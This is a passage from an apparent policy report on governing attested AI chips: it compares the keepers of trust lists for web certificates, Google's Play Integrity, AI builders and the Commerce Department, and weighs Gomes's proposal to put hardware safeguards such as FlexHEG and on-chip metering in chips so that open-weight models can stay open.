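| Published criteria | Yes, in detail | Partly | Each builder sets its own | Commerce would write them |
| List keepers | Four main ones | Google | Each builder | Commerce, with chip makers running checks |
| Public log | Yes | No | None announced | None announced |
| Appeal | Public discussion, no independent body | Google or a competition authority | Whatever the contract provides | Depends on Commerce's rules |
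| Exit | Users can change browser, but issuers need every major list | Apps can keep their own list, but phone owners can't make them | An open-weight model or another builder | Chips the rules don't cover, usually weaker ones |

Web certificates have the best arrangement of the four, mainly because outsiders can see what issuers do and what browser makers require of them. Even there, an issuer that a browser maker treats unfairly cannot appeal to anyone independent.

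AI companies could copy parts of this system with little effort. A developer could publish which chip makers it accepts, log every change with a reason, and give notice before removing a maker, except in an emergency. A public log of every key released would be a worse idea, since it could show competitors who a developer's customers are and how many machines they run.

The number of list keepers is a poor guide to how much power each one has. A refusal matters less when others whom the refused party needs will rely on a different list. Four browser makers can each exclude a certificate issuer from most of the market, but if ten model builders kept separate lists, a chip maker could do well with only three of them accepting it. Google is the only keeper of the Play Integrity list, and its power would shrink quickly if large banks began to accept other systems.

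### Attested hardware instead of restricted weights

Some researchers would use attested hardware to make open-weight models safer instead of restricting them. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) makes this case from the perspective of countries with little compute. Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, cites a count in which only 39 countries host public cloud regions, and 30 of those offer GPUs. For other countries, open-weight models are one of the few ways to run capable AI under their own control. Restricting the models would make these countries more dependent on foreign clouds and push some users towards smuggled chips and unsupervised providers.

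Gomes proposes leaving the weights open and putting safeguards in the chips. The chips could record training runs and limit the computation available to programs without valid attestation. One design, FlexHEG, uses a second processor in a tamper-proof enclosure to monitor everything that enters or leaves the AI chip. Gomes adds software safeguards, legal liability and an international body somewhat like the International Atomic Energy Agency, because no single layer would be enough.

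It is plausible that restrictions push activity out of sight, but hardware checks are a poor remedy for one of the main dangers, which is further training that weakens a model's safeguards. Gomes cites an experiment in which researchers did this with ten examples for less than $0.20. Any limit low enough to catch such training would also stop much harmless work. Smaller open models run on ordinary computers that lack these hardware checks. Attested chips are better suited to large training runs and to services that need many data-centre chips.

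On-chip metering is also years away. Nobody has built a working prototype, and Ansari cites one estimate of 18 months to four years for development and another four years for wide deployment, or five and a half to eight years in total. Ansari describes a design with 10,000 small security blocks on each chip, which would use only about 0.5% of the transistors on an Nvidia H100.

The strongest objection to Gomes's remedy for dependence on a few AI companies is that it would itself depend on even fewer chip makers. Today a Brazilian ministry that has downloaded an open-weight model can run it without anyone's permission. With licensed chips, it would depend on the chip maker that installed the keys, whoever issues the licences, and the government that can give orders to either. Ansari points out that such controls are practical only while a few companies make the advanced chips.

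An international body could reduce this problem if no single state controlled the list. For example, a chip could accept a licence signed by any three of five independent institutions. No government could then issue a licence alone, or block one that three of the other institutions supported. The chip maker could still add a secret key of its own at the factory, so the institutions would also need the right to inspect how it makes the chips.
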